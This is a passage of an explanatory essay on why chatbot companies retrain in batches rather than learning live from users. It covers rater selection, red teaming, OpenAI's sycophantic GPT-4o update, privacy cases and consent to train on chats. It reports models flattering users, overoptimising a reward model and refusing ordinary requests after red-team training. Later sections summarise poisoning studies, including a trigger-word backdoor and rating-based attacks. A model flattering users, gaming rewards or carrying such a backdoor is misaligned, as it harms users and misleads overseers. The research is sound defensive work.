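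Anthropic chose its raters more informally than OpenAI did. About 20 prolific workers had supplied about 80 per cent of the early data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept the people who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not screen workers by the quality of their choices. They later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, a rate they called poor.

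For about five weeks, Anthropic updated the chatbot roughly once a week. Each time, it added the newest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and new chatbots, and gave those chatbots only to the paid crowdworkers, who then produced the next comparisons. Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online" training, but note that their use of "online" is unusual because "we retrain a new model per iteration". In the terms used here, it is batch retraining on a short schedule.

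Anthropic's researchers updated their models this often to get better data. A reward model is least reliable among very good answers, because its training data contains few of them. A better chatbot gives the raters better answers to compare, so the next reward model can learn finer distinctions. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, the team trained one chatbot on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest phase and another on the same number drawn equally from three phases, including the one with weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. Like Meta's researchers, the team found that feedback is more useful when it concerns the current model's behaviour, which is a reason to shorten the delay between use and training.

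Anthropic also paid people to provoke its models into behaving badly, as trolls had done with Tay. This is *red teaming*, attacking a system to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation and, at each turn, to choose the more harmful of two replies. The workers made nearly 39,000 attempts, and about 50 workers made some 80 per cent of them.

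The reward model learned to give lower scores to the replies the attackers chose, so a successful attack taught the chatbot what to avoid. The attackers' messages were as hostile as any Tay received, but they labeled the replies sincerely, unlike Meta's simulated trolls. Larger chatbots trained by reinforcement learning on this data were harder to provoke than smaller ones, while the other types Anthropic tested showed no such trend.

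The method made chatbots overcautious in a way that Zo's users would have recognised. At an earlier stage of the project, many of them recommended therapy or professional help whenever somebody expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the red-teaming task. Workers had always picked the worse reply, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. The team partly solved the problem by including a larger share of ordinary requests for help in the last round of training.

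### The reasons they gave

Ouyang and colleagues do not mention Tay when they explain their choice of prompts and raters, and neither do Bai and colleagues when they explain the weekly updates. The reasons they give are consent, privacy, variety and better data. The omission is only weak evidence against Tay's influence, because if Tay had made live learning unthinkable by 2022, papers like these might still not have mentioned it.

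OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) does not mention Tay, though a company's account of misuse is a more natural place for the story. The paper covers two years of giving outside developers access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had mainly expected people to use the models for propaganda campaigns, a worry it traced to its own research on malicious uses of AI from 2018 onwards. It had therefore capped the length of the models' output. A trial of longer texts showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. It had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, including some promoting dubious medical products and others role-playing racist fantasies.

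The racist role-play is the closest of these to Tay, since users again got a model to produce racist text. But they did it through the context, and the post contains nothing about users corrupting a model's weights. OpenAI's remedies were to review what customers were building, limit how much they could use the models, and begin with small private tests. It admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's original training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

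OpenAI traces its practice of releasing models in stages to GPT-2, an earlier language model, rather than to Tay. *How we think about safety and alignment* recalls that in 2019 the company at first held back GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI now favours "iterative deployment", releasing a series of systems and learning from each one. This is close to what Peter Lee recommended two days after Tay's launch, although OpenAI does not credit him. Many people concluded from Tay that learning from humans was dangerous, but OpenAI's guidance to other developers, *Best practices for deploying language models*, recommends a controlled form of it, learning from human feedback, as one way to reduce unsafe behaviour.

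At least one person who helped Anthropic collect attacks on its chatbots in 2022 had Tay in mind that year. Ethan Perez was a co-author of Anthropic's red-teaming paper and the lead author of an earlier paper it discusses, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The earlier paper opens with Lee's sentence about the "critical oversight" that had left Tay exposed. It argues that human testers will always miss some weaknesses, as Microsoft's had, and proposes using one language model to search for failures in another.

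This is good evidence that Tay influenced testing, but not that it influenced training. Perez and his colleagues describe Tay as a bot that hostile users had provoked into sending offensive tweets, and they draw no lesson about live learning. Even for testing, Tay was one example among several. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, as its example of the public steering a released system, because players found that they could get the game to discuss anything.

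### What ChatGPT's users contribute

Forty contractors can't represent the hundreds of millions of people who now use ChatGPT, and OpenAI has a lot of data on what those people like. Users affect later versions of the model in several ways.

Companies can train models on users' messages, as OpenAI did with Playground prompts for InstructGPT. The Stanford review found six companies doing this, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies can also use users' ratings as a reward. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a company can train a model to produce answers like those that users approved of.

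Users also influence which finished model OpenAI releases. Before a general release, the company gives the new version to a small number of people and compares it with the old one in an *A/B test*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures used: thumbs up and down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test does not change either model's weights.

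All of this happens between releases. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately, combined the successful ones in a single model, and tested that model. A user's thumbs up might therefore affect the public chatbot weeks or months later, along with a vast number of others.

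ChatGPT's saved memory can make the model seem to learn much faster than it does. If a user mentions being a vegetarian in March and gets meatless recipes in April, the program has only added a saved note to the context. The model's weights are the same as for a user who eats meat.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote that, as well as flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A model that does this to somebody in a mental health crisis, or somebody about to make a ruinous decision, can cause more harm than an offensive tweet.

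The company watched the reactions over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, as Microsoft had done with Bing, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably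 amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 35% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

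Raising the weight from 30 to 35 per cent leaves the candid answer ahead, so a test of that change would show no problem. Another increase of the same size reverses the order. Reinforcement learning then makes the difference much larger than the table suggests, because it keeps making the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and its signals were certainly more complicated than these.

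The two explanations differ slightly about the ratings. In the first, OpenAI said it normally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models. In the second, it wrote that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on such feedback. Both could be true if the company had previously used ratings differently or given them less influence, but it did not say whether it had. It never claimed that the ratings alone had caused the problem. It had seen some cases in which a user's saved memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

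Before OpenAI released the model, its results on automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by "a malicious user", but the people this model harmed were not malicious. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it and the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

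In the A/B test, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because the company had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then judged it partly by the same measure. If people give flattery a thumbs up, flattery will improve both the training score and the test result. A flattering answer may also please someone today and do harm a month later, after the test has ended.

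OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model, in what its staff call "vibe checks". Some of them said this one felt slightly off, and a few were more concerned about its change in tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

Anthropic's researchers had seen the underlying weakness three years earlier. Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained chatbots against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the one used in training scored the chatbot higher than the other did, which suggests that the chatbot was learning to score well on that particular reward model. They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links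 that did not work, and warned that human raters would stop penalising a model's errors once they became subtle enough. These raters were paid, selected and told that lying was not helpful. ChatGPT users who click a thumbs-up have had no such instructions and may do so just because they are in a good mood.

In April 2025, OpenAI had already taken almost every precaution that people usually recommend after Tay. The model's weights were fixed while people used it, the feedback was delayed and combined with other signals, and staff tested the result. OpenAI's account includes no coordinated attack or trolls. The filters that Meta's researchers designed would not have helped much either, because they detect users who disagree with the majority, and this problem came from ordinary users' sincere preferences.

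Batch retraining still made the failure easier to repair. OpenAI had a complete earlier version that it knew well, and all users were back on it within about five days of the start of the release. If the weights had been changing continually in response to ratings, the flattery might have increased gradually over months, with no single release as the cause. But the scheduled update also spread the problem to all ChatGPT users within two days.

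OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with behaviour and personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done so this time because it expected few people to notice the change.

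OpenAI said it would revise how it collected and used feedback to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. It described a thumbs down as often useful because it "usually means something went wrong". Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click, and OpenAI did not explain how it would measure it. The company also planned to offer several default personalities and to let users influence their own conversations with real-time feedback. If that feedback goes only into the context, the model can flatter a user who enjoys it without being trained to flatter others.

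## Luda, ChatGPT in Italy and consent to train on conversations

A company that wants to learn from its users' messages needs a right to use them. A message to a chatbot may contain a medical question, a friend's address or unpublished source code, and the person who typed it may object to training for reasons unrelated to trolls. The European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 27 April 2016, five weeks after Tay's launch, and the law took effect in May 2018. If chatbot makers became more careful with conversations in those years, privacy law could explain the change just as well as Tay does.

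### Lee Luda

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda seemed to repeat Tay's failure. Scatter Lab, a Seoul company, gave it the character of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021 people complained that Luda was making racist and homophobic remarks and insulting disabled people, and Scatter Lab withdrew it that month. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021), press reports led the country's Personal Information Protection Commission to open an investigation on 12 January.

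The commission wanted to know where Luda's sentences had come from. Two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, had collected their users' messages from KakaoTalk, a messaging service. Verdict reports that people had downloaded Science of Love 7.5 million times by 2020. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people and made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database. Luda replied to users by sending one of these messages.

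Luda therefore drew its replies from a store of past messages, as Cleverbot did. Cleverbot's users had at least typed theirs to the chatbot, while the women whose words Luda repeated had been writing to people they knew. A stranger could receive, word for word, a message one of them had sent to a boyfriend.

Scatter Lab defended itself by citing the terms that people accepted when they logged in to the older apps, which listed "New Service Development" among the uses of their data. The commission decided that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from those words, so the users had not given explicit consent. It also found that the company had posted AI models and 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages revealed 22 first names, 34 places, and whether the people were friends or lovers. Scatter Lab was also accused of collecting data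 from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

On 28 April 2021 the commission announced eight violations of the privacy law and penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company had used. It was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Its chairman said the experts it consulted had disagreed about the case.

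The penalties were for using private messages without proper consent, which would have broken the same law even if Luda had been polite. Training on messages from willing volunteers would probably have been legal, even if the chatbot had turned out just as rude. The offensive replies may well have come from the same private messages, because people write things to friends that they would not say in public, and a user could bring up such a line by raising the right subject. If so, users did not have to teach Luda to be offensive. The replies mattered to the case only because the publicity brought in the regulator, after the messages had been on GitHub for more than a year.

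Holding data before training gives a company time to filter out trolls, but it would not have solved Scatter Lab's problem. Scatter Lab had collected the messages before it trained on them, and it had no right to use them. The chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said companies may not use data collected for one service for another "without clearly informing and obtaining explicit consent". A company that informed its users and got their consent could still train on their conversations.

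### The Italian order

ChatGPT's difficulties in Italy began on 20 March 2023, when a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, and OpenAI wrote to 440 Italians who could have been affected. Ten days after the leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

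Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023) summarises the grounds for the two-page order: OpenAI had given people no privacy notice, it had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, and ChatGPT's statements about people were not always correct. The Garante also objected that nothing kept young children from using ChatGPT, but it did not cite hostile users as a ground.

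The question of legal basis affects training most directly. The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on one of a few grounds, and OpenAI had three to consider. It could rely on its contract with the user, if it needed the data to supply the service, or it could ask for consent. It could also claim a *legitimate interest*, a purpose of its own that it has weighed against the interests of the people concerned, who may then object.

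On 11 April the Garante told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely on either consent or legitimate interest instead. If OpenAI chose legitimate interest, it had to give users an easy way to object. It had until 30 April to comply with this and most of the other demands. On 28 April OpenAI replied that it had chosen legitimate interest and was offering an opt-out form. ANSA (2023) reported the same day that Italians could use ChatGPT again.

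The legal basis for training largely determines how much data a company gets. A company that relies on consent can train only on the chats of people who agree, while one that relies on legitimate interest can use the chats of everyone who doesn't object. The Garante allowed OpenAI to use either basis, so the best-known privacy action against a chatbot ended with the company still training on its users' conversations by default.

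*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the regulator's final decision in the case, records OpenAI's explanation that it released ChatGPT as a free research preview, partly to collect feedback from a varied group of users, and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. OpenAI and its lawyers began to document a legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch. If Tay or the GDPR had scared OpenAI away from using people's input, it would have settled the legal basis before the launch or kept the chats out of training.

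In that final decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to show that it had identified any legal basis before it started training. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided. The court did not consider whether the training had been lawful, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision had been the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. European privacy law has therefore influenced chatbot companies mainly through the risk of an order like the one in 2023, which kept OpenAI out of the Italian market for four weeks.

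### Why business data is different

Business customers worried more about their own secrets than about regulators. An employee who pastes a contract or source code into a chatbot gives it to another company, and if that company trains on it, a later model might reproduce it for a competitor. Neowin's *OpenAI no longer uses API customer data to train its LLMs*, from May 2023, mentions that Samsung had banned its employees from using chatbots such as ChatGPT because of leaks.

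This fear is nearly the reverse of the one people took from Tay, because customers with secrets worry about what other people might get out of a model rather than what trolls might put into it. Abuse filters don't help these customers, since they wouldn't catch confidential source code.

OpenAI had already announced on 1 March 2023 that it would no longer train on data customers sent through its API (application programming interface) unless they opted in. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep the data for 30 days by default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* presents the change as one result of six months of collecting feedback from API customers. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* adds that the feedback concerned privacy and security. In May, Altman told CNBC, "Customers clearly want us not to train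 on their data," as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI No Longer Relies On API Customer Data To Train ChatGPT*.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason on the day it changed the policy, and its chief executive repeated that reason two months later, which is unusually good evidence of a motive. The Italian order cannot have been the cause, since it came four weeks after the announcement. The Samsung ban is also a weak explanation, because Neowin mentions it only in May, but it shows what kind of customer OpenAI risked losing.

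The new rule also deprived OpenAI of data it had found valuable. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* (2023) reports that the rule applied to the Playground, the web page where OpenAI had collected most of its customer prompts for InstructGPT. OpenAI gave up this source because its customers asked it to, not because trolls had spoiled the data.

### Opting out of ChatGPT's training

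People who used ChatGPT directly got a choice more slowly. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators, describes how their options changed. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users who did not want OpenAI to train on their chats had to contact its support service. OpenAI added an online form in February 2023, before the Italian order, and a switch in the settings in April, the month of the Italian deadline.

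OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* described the switch as an easier alternative to the existing process. When a user turned off chat history, OpenAI would not train on their new conversations and would delete them after 30 days. But anyone who wanted to keep their history had to let OpenAI train on it or find the separate form. The Canadian regulators called this a "deceptive design pattern", because keeping history and allowing training did not have to be linked. OpenAI separated the two choices a year later and introduced temporary chats, which it does not use for training.

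According to OpenAI, only a negligible number of Canadians had used these options to opt out by October 2023, so nearly everyone stayed on the default, which allowed training. The regulators thought that many users had never realised OpenAI might train on their chats and that others had not wanted to lose their history, though the low number could also mean that users did not mind.

The investigators also found that OpenAI used only a subset of chats for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It separated them from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove certain identifying details, and told reviewers to exclude anything personal. The filter could miss a remark about a person's health or sexuality if it came without a name or number. The regulators accepted that collecting chats for this purpose was necessary and proportionate, but they objected to how OpenAI had sought consent. Three of the four concluded that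 it should have obtained express consent, because many users in 2022 would not have expected OpenAI to train on their chats and the chats could be sensitive.

The Canadian regulators disagreed about what should happen next. The federal office accepted that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent, partly because the company has a better tool for removing personal details and partly because the public has become familiar with how companies train AI. The second reason is awkward, since people came to expect the practice largely because companies had been doing it. British Columbia and Alberta made no finding on the newer measures for chats, but in the same report they refused to treat changing public expectations as consent for training on text from the web.

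Quebec's regulator decided that account holders had received adequate notice, but it objected to the default setting. Since September 2023, Quebec's law has required services with privacy settings to default to the most confidential one, and ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting was on by default. OpenAI argued that confidentiality means not disclosing information to outsiders, and that training is an internal use. The regulator replied that the rule protects personal information from collection to disposal. If other countries adopted Quebec's reading, companies would lose most of the chats they now get from people who never change their settings.

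### Anthropic's change of terms

Anthropic, which had used consumers' chats for training only if they agreed, moved closer to OpenAI's approach in 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August, it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by 8 October (originally 28 September). Anthropic would keep the data for five years if they agreed and continue to delete it after 30 days if they refused. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic promised not to use deleted ones in future training.

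Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opting in to opting out. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) likewise says that users had to select refusal in a pop-up window or in their settings. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Every existing user had to respond, but a person who clicked through the window without changing anything consented to training on their conversations.

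Nine years after Tay, Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons for training on users' conversations. It said the data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, and would also improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning.

Both companies' rules separate consumers from organisations:

| Product | Does the company train on conversations? | How long does it keep them? |
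|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Yes, unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat | 30 days for chats with history turned off, under the April 2023 rule |
| OpenAI's API | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days by default, under the March 2023 rule |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and Anthropic's API | The 2025 change does not apply to them | Separate commercial terms apply |

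The two groups differ in the kind of contract they have, not in whether they pay, since individuals on Pro and Max also pay. A large customer can refuse to sign until it gets the terms it wants, while an individual is asked to accept terms in a pop-up window.

These arrangements were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats, in its summary of the version effective 8 July 2026, that consumers can control whether the company trains on their conversations. OpenAI promised the Canadian regulators that people using ChatGPT on the web without an account would see a notice about training before their first message, instead of after it.

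### Permission and timing

Privacy and confidentiality explain much better than Tay does why companies exclude business data from training and let users opt out. They also limit when training can start, because a company has to inform people, and sometimes get their agreement, before it can use what they type.

Consent rules do not explain why companies wait weeks or months to train on conversations after users agree. None of these regulators objected to the speed of training or required companies to train in batches. If a user has agreed to training, that permission would also cover updating the weights a second after the message arrives.

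Some privacy duties are easier to meet if a company waits before training on conversations. The company needs time to remove names and addresses, and a promise not to train on deleted chats does little if training happens immediately. Correcting a model after training is harder. OpenAI told the Garante that it fixes false statements about people with further training where it can, and otherwise stops the model from giving out the information. But a day or two would be enough for most filtering, and users can still change their minds later, however long the company waits.

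The order of events also counts against privacy as the main cause of batch training. OpenAI and Meta were already retraining their models in batches before the Italian order, and OpenAI was using prompts from Playground users it had told about the training. Anthropic's five-year retention period suits a company that expects to use the same conversations for several versions of a model, since an online learner could use each message once and delete it.

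The closest thing to a test comes from OpenAI's business customers who opt in to training on their data. Their consent removes the legal and commercial obstacles, so if privacy were all that prevented live learning, OpenAI could update its models on their requests as they arrived. According to Maginative, the company says that its API models have finished training and that it does not update them in real time.

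## Engineering reasons to keep a deployed model fixed

Companies also have engineering reasons to keep a model's weights fixed while customers are using it. Most of these would apply even if every user were honest, polite and happy to have their conversations used for training.

### New training can erase old abilities

A neural network uses the same weights to answer questions about cookery, tax law and French grammar, so an update about one subject also affects the others. When new training causes a severe loss of what the network learned earlier, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, 27 years before Tay.

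For a small training step, the effect on something the model learned earlier is roughly:

change in loss on the old example = − step size × (gradient for the old example · gradient for the new example)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.1, and the gradients are (2, −1) for the old example and (−1, 2) for the new one. Training on the new example alone lowers its loss by about 0.5 but raises the old example's loss by about 0.4. Training on the average of the two lowers both losses by about 0.05, so the model learns the new example much more slowly but does not get worse on the old one. Mixing old examples with new ones is called *replay*, and it is easy for a company that retrains in batches and has kept its old data.

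O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting without replay. They taught a model with 4 billion weights 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a certain metal melts when it gets cold, then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46 per cent when they had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model, given the fact in its context instead, answered 91 per cent correctly, though the marking was more lenient.

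Whether the model retained an old fact depended little on how the researchers had taught it, and much more on how they taught later facts. Accuracy on an old fact was 44 to 48 per cent after they taught ten later facts with varied examples, but only 8 to 9 per cent after they taught ten by repetition. In a chatbot that learned live, what strangers typed in the afternoon would therefore affect how much the model retained from that morning.

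Forgetting does not reliably remove a bad lesson, either. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that a model had been taught by repetition but now got every question about wrong. Typically, 69 per cent of the training's effect on the log-probability of the original sentence remained.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026), which describes a method for updating a model repeatedly, also reports a large loss. After learning four sets of 500 facts in turn, the model had kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first set. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model could forget its safety training in the same way, because the weights that make it refuse harmful requests also change when it learns something else.

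### Tests describe one version

Safety test results go out of date when a model's weights change. If a test takes a week and the model changes every day, the results apply to a version that is several updates old by the time the test ends.

The Oxford initiative illustrates the problem with an imagined coding assistant that refuses to write malware. Some users reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If the assistant trains on users' satisfaction, it may gradually learn to give in when people object, which would make the original test result wrong even though nobody attacked the system. OpenAI's 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, makes this scenario plausible.

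A company could try to solve this by running a short automatic test after each update and undoing any update that failed. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) built such a system in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*. Small language models learned from a stream of true and false claims, 16 at a time, which is close to online learning. After each batch, the program tested the model on up to 200 unrelated facts and restored the earlier weights if the model's answers had got worse.

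The test did not keep out the lies. When a simulated judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time chose which claims to learn, about 22 per cent of the learned claims were false, with or without the test. A lie about one fact hardly affects a model's answers about others, so the test could not detect it. When the test rejected a group, it threw out the true claims along with the false ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich had designed the test as their main safety check and called the result a disappointment. They suggest that questions closely related to each new claim might work better, but did not try this.

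Constantly testing a live learner may also teach it to pass the tests without making it safer, according to the Oxford initiative. An operator could avoid some of this by keeping the testers' conversations out of the training data. The initiative also proposes logging what the model has learned and limiting how far it may drift before retesting, but says none of these ideas is fully developed.

### Shared weights, stable versions and cost

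Training a shared model on one user's feedback changes its answers for everyone, which is a problem even when the feedback is harmless. If one user wants short answers and another wants long ones, a single set of weights cannot satisfy both.

A company can personalise a chatbot more safely by storing what it learns about each user separately. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes one method, which uses a user's past corrections to calculate how the model's internal activity should shift to suit that person, then applies the shift whenever they ask something. The weights stay frozen, and a hostile user can spoil only their own version, as with saved memory. Companies can therefore provide much of what people want from a chatbot that learns without changing the shared weights.

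Businesses also need a model to behave consistently over time. If an insurer has tested its claims software with one version of a model, a small change in how the model formats its answers could break the software. The Oxford initiative notes that people can refer unambiguously to "GPT-4-0613", a dated version of an OpenAI model. A model that changes continually has no such natural versions. If it gives harmful advice, investigators may struggle to tell whether the cause was the original training or something it learned later. An operator could save copies of the weights every hour, but would still have to find the last good one.

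Training also takes more memory and coordination than answering questions. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training all of them with Adam, a common method, typically requires about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, because the program must also store gradients, running averages of the gradients and a more precise copy of the weights. A large service runs many identical copies of its model at once, so to train on live input it would have to combine the updates from all of them and keep sending out new weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls training all of a model's weights "unrealistic for frequent or online adaptation".

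Cost is still a weaker reason than the others, because a program can train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones fixed. Metales and Grabenheinrich did this with a model of 1.5 billion weights, and each run through their whole stream of claims took 5 to 12 minutes on a laptop. Doing the same for a model hundreds of times larger with millions of users would be expensive, but the biggest AI companies could probably afford it.

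### How much damage hostile users can do

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, directly tested what many people think happened to Tay. They took two chatbots, one built on the language model BART and the other a small version of Meta's BlenderBot, and retrained each on its own conversations. Other chatbots played the users, because asking real people to hold thousands of abusive conversations would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. In some conversations, an automated attacker sent abusive messages. They trained the chatbots to imitate only the users' side, as Hancock and colleagues had done with the self-feeding chatbot.

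They then sent the retrained chatbots ordinary messages and toxic ones, and counted the toxic replies. These are the results for abuse written by a chatbot that the team had trained for the purpose:

| Conversations containing abuse | BART chatbot, ordinary messages | BART chatbot, toxic messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
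| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

A little abuse in the training data mostly affected replies to people who were already being abusive. It took a lot more abuse to make the chatbots insult polite users. But 30 per cent is a plausible figure for a public chatbot, since about that share of BlenderBot 3's users had adversarial conversations, though with less abuse in each. BlenderBot resisted the abuse better than the BART chatbot, perhaps because Meta had trained it on conversations chosen to show empathy and other good qualities. The true rates were probably higher than those in the table, because the program that counted toxic replies missed about a third of toxic text in a separate test.

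The researchers also trained chatbots to turn abusive only when a message contained a particular word. When 30 per cent of conversations contained attacks, one version of BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 99.5 per cent of messages with the word and 0.6 per cent of those without it. This model would have passed a safety test that never used the word.

Filters worked well against attackers who did not expect them. The most effective defence removed toxic examples before training and checked the chatbot's replies. It cut toxic replies from 60.5 to 5.4 per cent in the worst case in the table, but the figure rose to 18.2 per cent when the attackers disguised their abuse to get past filters. Perspective API, a widely used commercial filter, caught only 17.3 per cent of the toxic examples at its recommended setting, so the team had to make it stricter.

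The study used simulated users and chatbots that were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers did not try to detect and ban malicious accounts. They also retrained the chatbots periodically, so the experiment shows what can go wrong when training in batches. Weeks and colleagues nevertheless call Tay a real-world case of the attack. In the slides for the study, Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) write that the Tay incident "resulted from dialog-based learning", their term for retraining on conversations, and cite two newspaper articles from March 2016. Neither the paper nor the slides add any evidence about how Tay worked.

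Users can also do damage with ratings alone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, examined an attacker with no special access, who could write prompts and vote answers up or down but not write the answers. They trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 to 65 per cent, depending on the form of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check would not have caught the problem.

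The attack worked even when most ratings were honest. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false story 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts. The same limit on ratings would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker used only 100.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time in a preliminary test. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 per cent of open-ended answers after the standard attack. It is apparently easier to strengthen a fault the model already has than to teach it a new falsehood. A different training method also reduced the effect, to 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions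 and 5 per cent on open-ended ones.

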